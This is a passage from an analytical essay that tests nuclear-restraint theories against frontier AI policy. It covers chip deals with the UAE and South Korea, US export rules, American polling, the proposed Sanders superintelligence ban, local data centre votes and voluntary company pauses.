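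His account of Argentina even reverses his general argument, because in it domestic politics changed the security environment. He writes that the Falklands defeat helped bring down the generals, and that the change of government then eased tensions with other countries and made it possible to give up a weapons programme.

The Ukrainian case fits Farago's argument better. The government insisted on security assurances in an international document and gave up the weapons after receiving those assurances. He adds that many Ukrainians did not then see Russia as an enemy to deter, but *A theory of nuclear disarmament* describes a period in which border conflicts and Russian attempts to restore the old empire seemed real possibilities. Both may be right about different Ukrainians, but if leaders or voters could disagree so much about the danger, the danger alone did not determine the decision.

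### Replies and combinations

Defenders of the other explanations have made a similar point about threats in general, arguing that leaders respond to their own judgement of what missiles and borders mean. Menzies and Gorton faced the same China, but only Gorton wanted an Australian bomb. If Hymans and Rublee are right, security concerns depend partly on identity and norms, which is the reverse of Farago's claim.

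A theory that traces every perception of danger to identity can become as hard to disprove as one that treats every motive as a security motive. The fairest test is whether policy changes when the danger changes suddenly but the leader stays the same. Iran faced such a shift under Khomeini, and its policy changed. Switzerland faced a less direct threat in 1968, and its policy did not change.

Comparisons between states can also count against the security model. Of the four states that held Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991, only Russia kept a nuclear arsenal, even though it inherited most of the Soviet armed forces and faced few credible threats from its neighbours. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* makes this comparison and adds that France and Britain have never been in more danger than dozens of states that could have built the bomb and did not. A strict security theorist could answer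 that strong states keep weapons because they can. That is plausible, but it explains their arsenals by power and opportunity rather than by danger.

The security model in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) classifies states by the threat they face, their strength relative to their enemies and the protection they receive from allies. A weak state without a protector may badly want a bomb but fear that an enemy would attack before the bomb was ready. That fear could help explain the restraint of Egypt, whose reactors Israel could have bombed. It explains less well why Nasser hesitated in 1961, when Israel's reactor was still under construction too.

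In her reply to reviewers, Solingen is more moderate and objects only to studies that leave out domestic politics. Bell's results are a reason to apply her warning to every variable, including her own.

Most of these scholars now accept that causes combine, but this explains little unless they also say how. In some cases, one cause may work only when another is present. Sagan, for example, thinks the NPT made foreign threats credible and foreign money acceptable in Ukraine. Even Farago grants that, without the treaty and the norms of the 1990s, Ukraine might have seen an arsenal as a mark of high status. On these accounts, removing either the norm or the outside pressure might have changed the result, so it is pointless to ask what percentage of the decision was due to the norm.

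In other countries, different causes may have mattered at different stages. In Switzerland and Egypt, for example, the reasons for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty differed from the reasons the weapons effort had faded.

*A theory of nuclear disarmament* concludes that a nuclear-armed state disarms only when there is both political conflict over the weapons and social stigma. It notes that South Africa fits this imperfectly, because its arsenal was secret and its government never had to defend the bomb in public. The evidence also comes from only four states, all of which gave up their weapons between about 1989 and 1996. Anything common in world politics during those years will appear in all four cases and so look necessary.

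One way to test a claim that several causes worked together is to look for a state where one of them was missing. In the early 1980s South Africa was already an international outcast and the nonproliferation norm was well established, but its government went on building weapons. Stigma and outside pressure were therefore not enough to stop it. By the end of the decade the military threat from Angola had eased and the country had a new president, but these changes came within about a year of each other, so the case cannot show which change led the government to disarm.

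## Would economically open states forgo frontier AI?

Solingen's explanation of nuclear restraint is the easiest to apply to another technology. In her account, outward-looking governments renounce the bomb because keeping the option would reduce their access abroad and strengthen their rivals at home. If frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the time) had the same two effects, such governments should hold back from it too. In 2025 and 2026 it mostly had the opposite effects. Governments that pursued AI gained chips and foreign partners, and exporters and investors were among those who profited.

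### Which states have a choice

National AI restraint is a state's choice to forgo or limit frontier AI that it could build or host. Most states train no frontier model because they lack the money, chips and engineers, so we can't infer their motives from the absence of a model. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect that only well-resourced states that control laboratories, data centres and chip factories could develop superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Costs are already high below that level. The computing campus planned in Abu Dhabi should cost more than $30 billion, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). Counting every country without a frontier model as an abstainer would repeat the mistake that makes the NPT look stronger than it is.

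More states can host frontier AI than can build it. A country with land and cheap power can let a foreign company run a data centre there without training any model of its own. A government that turned the company away would be showing restraint, and it would lose the investment.

In AI, the United States and China resemble the first five nuclear powers, which Solingen's theory leaves out. Their rivalry is therefore not evidence against the theory, even though both countries trade heavily, but the theory could explain restraint only among the states behind them in AI. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They add that the IAEA's inspections apply largely to regional powers and that great powers have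 not submitted to anything similarly invasive.

The argument applies best to states that have money and engineers but need foreign chips, such as the United Arab Emirates and South Korea. South Korea is an especially useful case because it has already forgone the bomb.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has the foreign ties that Solingen's theory requires. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a US Commerce Department rule, describes it as the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and the source of more than $1 trillion in direct investment in the United States. AI has deepened this dependence. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that Nvidia supplies almost all the advanced chips, and that much of the software running on them comes from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle.

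The threat of losing foreign technology did change Emirati behaviour, but it did not make the UAE give up its AI plans. Until 2025 the United States blocked large chip sales to the Gulf because it feared that the chips would reach China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The closest Emirati parallel to a renunciation came when G42, the UAE's leading AI company, divested from the Chinese company Huawei. G42 kept its AI plans and got access to American chips.

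The Commerce Department's rule, which took effect on 10 July 2026, moved the UAE from two lists of countries that raise concerns about chemical, biological and missile proliferation to a list of close partners in export control. Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42 may now buy the most advanced American chips without a licence, as may certain American companies for their sites in the UAE. The department cited the UAE's support in the war against Iran, its investments and its controls on re-exports. None of these reasons concerns how capable a model the Emirati companies may train.

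When Sweden bought American reactor fuel, it accepted a limit on what it could do itself. The conditions on the UAE's American chips mainly determine who else may use them and who owns the companies. An Emirati government that wanted to keep its American suppliers would therefore have a reason to keep Chinese customers out, but not to train smaller models.

Other governments have also received chips for pursuing AI.

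| State | Chips | Announced | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 35,000, then licence-free purchases | 2025 and July 2026 | G42; Core42 and government agencies from 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 | 2025 | Humain, a state-owned company |
| South Korea | More than 260,000 | October 2025 | The government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver |
| Qatar | 300,000 | November 2026 | American-owned data centres (up to 200,000) and the state company QAI |
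| Israel | More than 200,000 by 2030 | November 2026 | Nvidia's partners |

These figures mix official approvals with company plans and include chips of different generations, so they can't be used to tell which country has the most computing power. They do show that the incentive has reversed. Argentina and Brazil lost access to foreign technology because their nuclear intentions were ambiguous, whereas ambitious AI plans have brought Gulf states technology they could not buy before.

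The Emirati deal still requires G42 and Core42 to reapply to keep their status if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that this requirement baffled export-control experts. The clause does not specify whether an American address would be enough or an American firm would have to buy a majority stake. Washington may want a way out of the deal if chips reach China, leverage in the next negotiation, or a stake in the company.

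G42 sells "sovereign AI", which lets governments run AI under their own legal control. If G42 were an American company, it would have to give American law enforcement any data covered by a warrant, wherever the data was stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise the core pitch". Solingen places the interests in openness and independence in rival coalitions, but G42 has both. It needs foreign chips, as outward-looking firms do, and it profits from independence, which is usually an inward-looking cause.

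The UAE is in a much stronger position than the indebted Argentina and Brazil of the 1980s, because it helps finance the American industry that supplies it. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42. If Washington cut off the UAE's chip supply, American investors would lose money too.

The National reported in November 2026 that President Trump had threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. Such a tax would make an Emirati AI programme more expensive, but it would not reward the UAE for limiting its models. Some of the executives and academics the newspaper quoted thought the tax could help home-grown AI companies in the Gulf. The American law of 1978 similarly encouraged enrichment work in Argentina and Brazil.

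War has been a heavier burden, but Gulf states have kept building data centres. Strikes in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data centre zones in the UAE, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had hit an Amazon site in Bahrain for supporting American intelligence. The Middle East has about one gigawatt of data centre capacity, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 planned, according to figures that EnterpriseAM cites. Stargate UAE, the OpenAI project on the Abu Dhabi campus, will alone add a gigawatt.

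Solingen's domestic argument hardly applies to the UAE. Menem could weaken Argentina's navy by taking the nuclear programme away from it. In Abu Dhabi, the same rulers control the state companies, the investment funds and the security services, so no reforming faction would gain by cutting the AI budget.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI programme is more ambitious in one respect, because the government is paying for domestic models. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage, to build national foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use as the basis for their products. The government promised about 530 billion won ($390 million) and set a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models.

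The companies involved in South Korea's national AI models resemble the coalition that Solingen expects to oppose a bomb. LG and SK are export conglomerates, and Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so they earn more when anyone builds a data centre. A South Korean bomb could lead to sanctions on their sales. The national models have instead attracted subsidies and chips, and no government is known to have threatened sanctions over them.

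Comparing nuclear weapons and frontier AI within South Korea holds its industry, its American alliance and the threat from North Korea roughly constant. The same exporters have reason to fear a nuclear weapons programme and to join an AI programme, as Solingen's argument implies. A theory of coercion implies the same, because the United States would punish South Korea for building a bomb but sells it the chips for its AI models. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations unless someone penalises countries for developing frontier AI.

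The programme also protects domestic producers, as inward-looking groups want. The ministry required teams to build their models independently, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud because its model had used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. Import barriers once protected Argentine and Brazilian industry in a similar way. If the winners come to depend on public contracts, they may lobby for preference over foreign models. An inward-looking coalition could then form around AI, although exporters helped to start the programme.

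Its supporters can also point to the danger of depending on others. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Foreign customers who relied on those models lost them. Fear of losing foreign technology therefore gives a trading country a reason to build its own AI, whereas in Solingen's account of the bomb the same fear discouraged the national programme.

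South Korea does set some limits. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce their risks. The law regulates how companies develop such models but does not require them to stop. If South Korean models stay behind the American ones, the cause is more likely to be a lack of money than restraint, since the promised subsidy is little more than 1 percent of the expected cost of the Abu Dhabi campus.

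### Whether AI is comparable to the bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The studies often mention the same differences: AI is software, private companies lead its development, inspectors would struggle to monitor it, and governments do not share a view of its dangers as they did of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Some scholars would say these differences meant the comparison was bound to fail. Hatz thinks it is still useful because it supplies theories of strategic rivalry, helps people take ambitious proposals seriously and shows which successful nuclear policies would not work for AI.

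The Emirati and South Korean cases support her on this point. Applying Solingen's theory to AI shows that the penalty for pursuing the technology is the part that doesn't hold. But the 43 studies are weak evidence that scholars in general find the comparison sound. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for governing AI or engaged too little with nuclear history, which likely excluded critics who simply rejected the analogy. Hatz's categories are early attempts at control, great-power strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. They do not include Solingen's subject, why capable states held back.

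AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the opposite case. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one changes the state's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. AI is also useful across the whole economy, and its inputs are harder to control than plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips into China, and anyone can copy software.

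Forgoing frontier AI would cost an open economy more than forgoing the bomb. A state that gives up the bomb keeps its power stations, trade and universities, whereas one that gave up frontier AI could lose productivity in any industry that would have used it. There is also no obvious point at which a government could say it had renounced frontier AI, as Sweden renounced nuclear weapons by ratifying the NPT.

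If AI's value grows gradually, slightly older or freely available models may also do most of what companies and armies need, and a state would lose little by letting others pay for the newest ones. AI Frontiers uses this point to argue against controls, since states would have less reason to stockpile restricted chips. The same point suggests that many open economies may stay behind the frontier to save money. They would look restrained, but they would probably change course as soon as the gap began to hurt them.

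The article concedes that superintelligence might create an all-or-nothing advantage, though it calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. Some Americans argue that their country must race to superintelligence because the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that assumption for the sake of argument and conclude that the race would defeat its own purpose. They argue that rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, that a system able to defeat the strongest armies would be catastrophic if its builders lost control of it, and that the few people who controlled it could overthrow democracy at home.

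They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint but each will race if it expects the other to. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better if p is above about 11 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the value given to mutual restraint. If it were 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50 percent.

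Fear of a rival can still produce a race. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. It builds one because the second danger is greater. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could lower that fear. The Australian Institute of International Affairs is more doubtful, because neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a pause unless it could confirm that the other was observing it.

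This argument for restraint is about security and has little to do with trade. It would matter to the UAE or South Korea mainly if the great powers agreed on a limit and required others to follow it. Katzke and Futerman believe that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the economy. If so, an open economy could renounce superintelligence and keep its commercial AI, much as NPT members keep their reactors. The programmes in Abu Dhabi and Seoul make this doubtful, since the chips that run commercial services can also train more capable models.

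### Linking chips and markets to limits

Solingen's mechanism could work for AI if a state that built models beyond an agreed limit lost something its exporters valued, and a state that accepted the limit kept it. Access to advanced chips is the most obvious candidate, because a few companies control the supply. Nvidia dominates chip design, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Emery-Xu and colleagues also see such chokepoints as an opportunity for international governance.

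The United States uses this leverage for a different purpose in its 2026 controls. An interim rule in force since 19 November aims to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting abroad the computing power they cannot import, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026). Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will give one of these companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the American measure of chip power, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An Emirati company could train its own model, as large as its chips allowed, without crossing that threshold.

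The same rule formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers. That earlier rule would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries, including the UAE but not South Korea, could import. The caps would have limited what states could build without rewarding those that chose to hold back. American policy has since moved further from the kind of condition that Solingen's mechanism requires.

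Economic openness does not protect a country from these controls either. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned recipients. The Commerce Department cited the risk that chips would be diverted. Singapore had joined an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains the day before the department filed the rule.

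That declaration, signed in San Francisco on 15 November, also included the UAE and South Korea. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) commits the ten signatories to protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) lists the five working groups they proposed, including one to promote "pro-innovation" policies and another to promote the adoption of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for AI. The group on security and resilience could in principle discuss limits on models, but the announced agenda does not mention any. For now, membership rewards states that build AI with American partners.

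The European Union comes closer to linking market access to limits. Its AI Act requires developers that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. This applies wherever the developers are based, so a South Korean company would have to comply to sell such a model there. But the law mainly makes exporters build more carefully, and it does not stop anyone from building a more powerful model.

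Most proposals that would fit Solingen's mechanism come from scholars. In "Chips for Peace", which Hatz summarises, Cullen O'Keefe suggests that participating states regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and restrict chips and other essential inputs to states that stay outside. Exporters would then have a material reason to support regulation at home. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose adapting the NPT to combine nonproliferation with rules on use, though they warn that this may work less well for AI than the NPT did for nuclear weapons. No chip-exporting government had adopted a condition of this kind by early December 2026.

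A supplier that tried it would face problems familiar from the nuclear case. China could replace foreign chips and has begun to do so. Within a year of Washington tightening its controls, the Chinese company SMIC made seven-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones. The United States would also have to give up sales that its own companies want, and other states might reject limits that did not bind American developers. According to research Hatz cites, the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed because the Soviet Union suspected it would preserve American dominance. Argentina and Brazil raised a similar objection to the NPT.

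The outcome of the 6 April 2027 deadline will give some indication of what the UAE would accept. If G42 gives up Emirati control to keep its chips, the UAE might also accept a limit on the size of G42's models, which would take away less of its independence. If the United States renews G42's status while the company remains under Emirati control, it may value Emirati money and bases too much to impose a stricter condition.

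## Public opinion, civil society and national identity as sources of restraint on frontier AI

Trade and investment mostly reward governments that pursue frontier AI, so restraint would probably have to come from elsewhere. In the nuclear cases, restraint sometimes came from a party organisation, such as the Social Democratic women in Sweden, and sometimes from officials or a leader's idea of the nation. The United States is the best place to look for similar influences on AI because it leads the field, and so has something to give up, and because its citizens can campaign and vote against the technology. Sagan's models of domestic politics and norms can also apply to a great power, unlike Solingen's theory.

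By early December 2026, American voters had restricted data centres in dozens of towns and the governor of Texas had paused new ones, but the federal government had set no limit on how capable AI systems may become.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans held this view (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) also reports how people rated the government's possible aims. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an October study by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. On data centres, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted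 to Ban Them* (The New Republic, 2026) cites a poll by the climate news site Heatmap, and *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports NBC's exit poll from the congressional elections of 3 November.

| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
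| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | The same adults | Keeping AI under human control | About 80% call it extremely or very important |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | The same adults | Competing with China | Slightly under half call it extremely or very important |
| Bryson Gillette | October | Voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | Over half opposed |
| Heatmap | August | The public | Data centres in their community | 75% opposed |
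| NBC | 3 November | People who voted | A new data centre in their community | 76% opposed |
| NBC | 3 November | People who voted | Weight of data centres in their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |

Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want a ban, a safety law or just slower change at work. As reported, none of these poll questions included a downside of slowing down. South Korean support for a bomb fell when pollsters mentioned a downside, and support for slowing AI might also fall if pollsters told people that China would then take the lead. The AP-NORC poll comes closest to testing this. Fewer respondents cared strongly about competing with China than about human control, but they could call both important without choosing between them.

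Voters also rank the issue lower than the exit poll suggests. Nazzaro and Frazin write that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy were voters' main concerns. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that a Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but that voters put the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. People can call many issues "major" when they rate them one at a time, but they have to choose between them when they rank them.

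The exit poll is also weak evidence about AI itself. The Free Press Journal describes the poll's question as covering AI and data centres together, whereas Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. A voter angry about her electricity bill and a voter afraid of losing control of AI could give the same answer. Pollsters would need to ask about the two subjects separately before anyone could compare these voters with the Swedes who opposed the bomb.

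Neither party has yet won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither, while 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. A politician could gain by taking up the issue, but neither party would yet be sure to lose many votes by neglecting it.

### The campaign to ban superintelligence

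In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the first bill to go further, with a permanent ban.

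Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence defines it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. The definition would be hard to apply, because AI systems exceed human ability in some tasks and fall short in others. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* makes a similar point, that regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough abilities had become unacceptable.

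Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that nobody should play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. In Sweden and Switzerland, the scientists close to the weapons work mostly wanted to continue it, so such open dissent is new. A few endorsements do not show how common such dissent is among the companies' staff.

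In the late 1930s, before the first atomic bomb was built, the physicist Leó Szilárd also tried to prevent a dangerous technology by urging colleagues to keep fission research secret. Hatz cites a study by Katja Grace that finds his success limited or ambiguous, although he made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Szilárd wanted his colleagues to withhold knowledge from a hostile government, whereas the AI employees want their own government to stop their employers and so depend on politicians.

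In December a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development. Its model was the American nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In 1982 voters approved a freeze in most of the states that held a referendum on it, but Washington never adopted one. Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, seeks less than permanent renunciation. He argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

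The Sanders bill had not left committee by November, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports, and Sanders intends to reintroduce it in January. The progressive wing he and Casar lead somewhat resembles the Swedish women's federation, in that both are minorities willing to embarrass their allies. But the Social Democrats governed Sweden, so a quarrel within the party was enough to make the prime minister delay, whereas the progressives in Congress face a president from the other party who opposes them.

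### Why delay helps the builders

Political deadlock helped opponents of the bomb in a way that it doesn't help opponents of AI. A government has to order and pay for a nuclear weapon, so when its members can't agree, the usual result is no bomb. Erlander only had to postpone the question and later refuse FOA's budget request. The Swiss cabinet withheld money from its planners, and Gorton's colleagues never let him reach a decision. Private companies pay for frontier AI and continue unless a government stops them, so the work goes on while American politicians disagree about it.

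Opponents therefore need to pass a law. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI, but the Associated Press finds no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

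The leading proposals would regulate how companies build AI. They include safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and, in some versions, a "kill switch" that lets a company stop its systems after a breach. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. In November a cross-party group of more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to curb the dangers without giving up American leadership.

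US states have acted sooner, although their laws have similar limits. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required much the same of companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It passed a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, unseated a senator in June by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, though the race was not necessarily about AI.

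The national government thus opposed a mild safety rule that a legislator from its own party had written. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. Trahan's November revision would let stricter state laws stand, so the outcome in the next Congress will affect whether states can set stricter rules than the federal government.

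Trump has said that slowing down would give China an advantage. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, written for Axios, Basu (2026) describes his attitude as "all gas, no brakes". Trump nevertheless signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia in September. It relies largely on internal and external auditors, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. Public concern may have made the accord more attractive to him, but several executives had been asking for rules, so its timing does not show that voters changed his mind.

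The US government can stop a model, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. But that order concerned a particular vulnerability, which Anthropic said rival systems could already reproduce, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. There is no sign that a public campaign caused the order or that the Commerce Department wanted to limit AI in general.

### Local votes against data centres

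Data centres need land, electricity and official approval, so local opponents can block them much as ministers blocked the Swiss centrifuges. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in all but the one in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, although the spending estimate comes from a group opposed to data centres.

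Many of the limits were narrow. Capital B describes the successful measures as bans or halts, but the National Law Review, which advises developers, found that several applied only to facilities above 25 megawatts or lasted only 180 days. A Kansas measure went much further, imposing a ten-year ban, which voters can reverse, on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count only 265,967 votes on local moratoriums. About 205,000 of these, or 77 percent, were for restriction, many of them in places where residents had already organised a petition. The national polls are therefore a better guide to how widespread the opposition is, though the ballots show that people will act on it.

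Candidates also ran against data centres. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken tough positions on them in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that well-funded groups supporting faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, list at least 47 winning congressional candidates who wanted a federal moratorium. A list of winners cannot show that the position helped, since Democrats did well almost everywhere. A better test would compare candidates who backed a moratorium with Democrats in similar districts who took no position.

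Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, is the clearest example of a leader who changed policy under public pressure. He had said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, after public opinion had turned against new data centres, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for them. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that officials were still issuing some. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only" and beat him with a promise of a full moratorium. Texas accounts for roughly a quarter of the American data centre capacity due by 2030, so her moratorium could slow the industry considerably.

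Even so, it would restrain only the hosting of AI, and companies could still build more capable models elsewhere. Analysts cited by the Free Press Journal expect projects to move to other states. Voters complained mainly about electricity, the size of the buildings and their lack of say in approvals, and Capital B adds pollution in Black communities to the list. A company that brought its own power supply and negotiated with residents could answer many of these complaints and still train a dangerous system. The National Law Review also expects the limits to benefit existing data centres, which would face less competition and earn higher rents.

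### Pauses by companies

The heads of the leading AI companies have asked for more oversight than the president wants. In June 2026 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that early government actions were at least a year behind AI's progress. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same, and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with Amodei.

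In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company needed stronger safeguards and that no incident had caused the delay. Smaller experiments continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability. OpenAI would raise these limits as safety techniques improved, whereas Sanders would never allow superintelligence.

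None of this is national AI restraint, because Anthropic can resume whenever it chooses and its delay does not bind its rivals or the US government. Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough and that only a law would make every company comply. Such a law would also spare Anthropic the commercial disadvantage of holding back alone, which matters more since it sold shares to the public in November. Amodei may therefore have a commercial reason to want the law as well as a sincere concern about the danger.

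The company pauses could still influence the government, because politicians find it harder to dismiss critics as ignorant when the people building a technology call it dangerous. But so far the executives' warnings have met political intransigence in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

### AI and the nation's standing

Trump has vowed to make the United States the "AI capital of the world", and he speaks of China as the rival that would gain from American caution. Hymans expects a leader who wants the bomb to show both pride and fear. But Trump's policy towards China does not consistently reflect fear. In December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that, according to records released in November 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American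 chips for Chinese buyers by May, although none had been shipped by then. Classifying him properly would require scoring speeches in which he was not defending his AI policy.

National identity is a weaker source of restraint on AI than it was on the bomb. A proud leader without an enemy, such as Whitlam, could do without the bomb, but AI brings prestige and growth as well as military power, so pride alone is reason enough to pursue it. A government that is fearful but not proud might rely on a stronger ally's AI, but most such governments could not build frontier systems anyway.

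A study by Joslyn Barnhart, cited by Hatz, found that prestige played a role in the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and this suggests a parallel with the United States and China. But Abbott's reversal in Texas shows that a politician can quickly drop the language of leadership when voters dislike what comes with it. A president may find this harder, because any limit can be described as a concession to a foreign rival.

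The European Union is the best-known government that presents itself as a regulator. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said there that she wanted Europe to be one of the leading AI continents. They disagreed about regulation, but both treated leadership in AI as a goal. The EU's identity as a regulator leads it to set conditions on powerful models but has so far given it no reason to forgo them.

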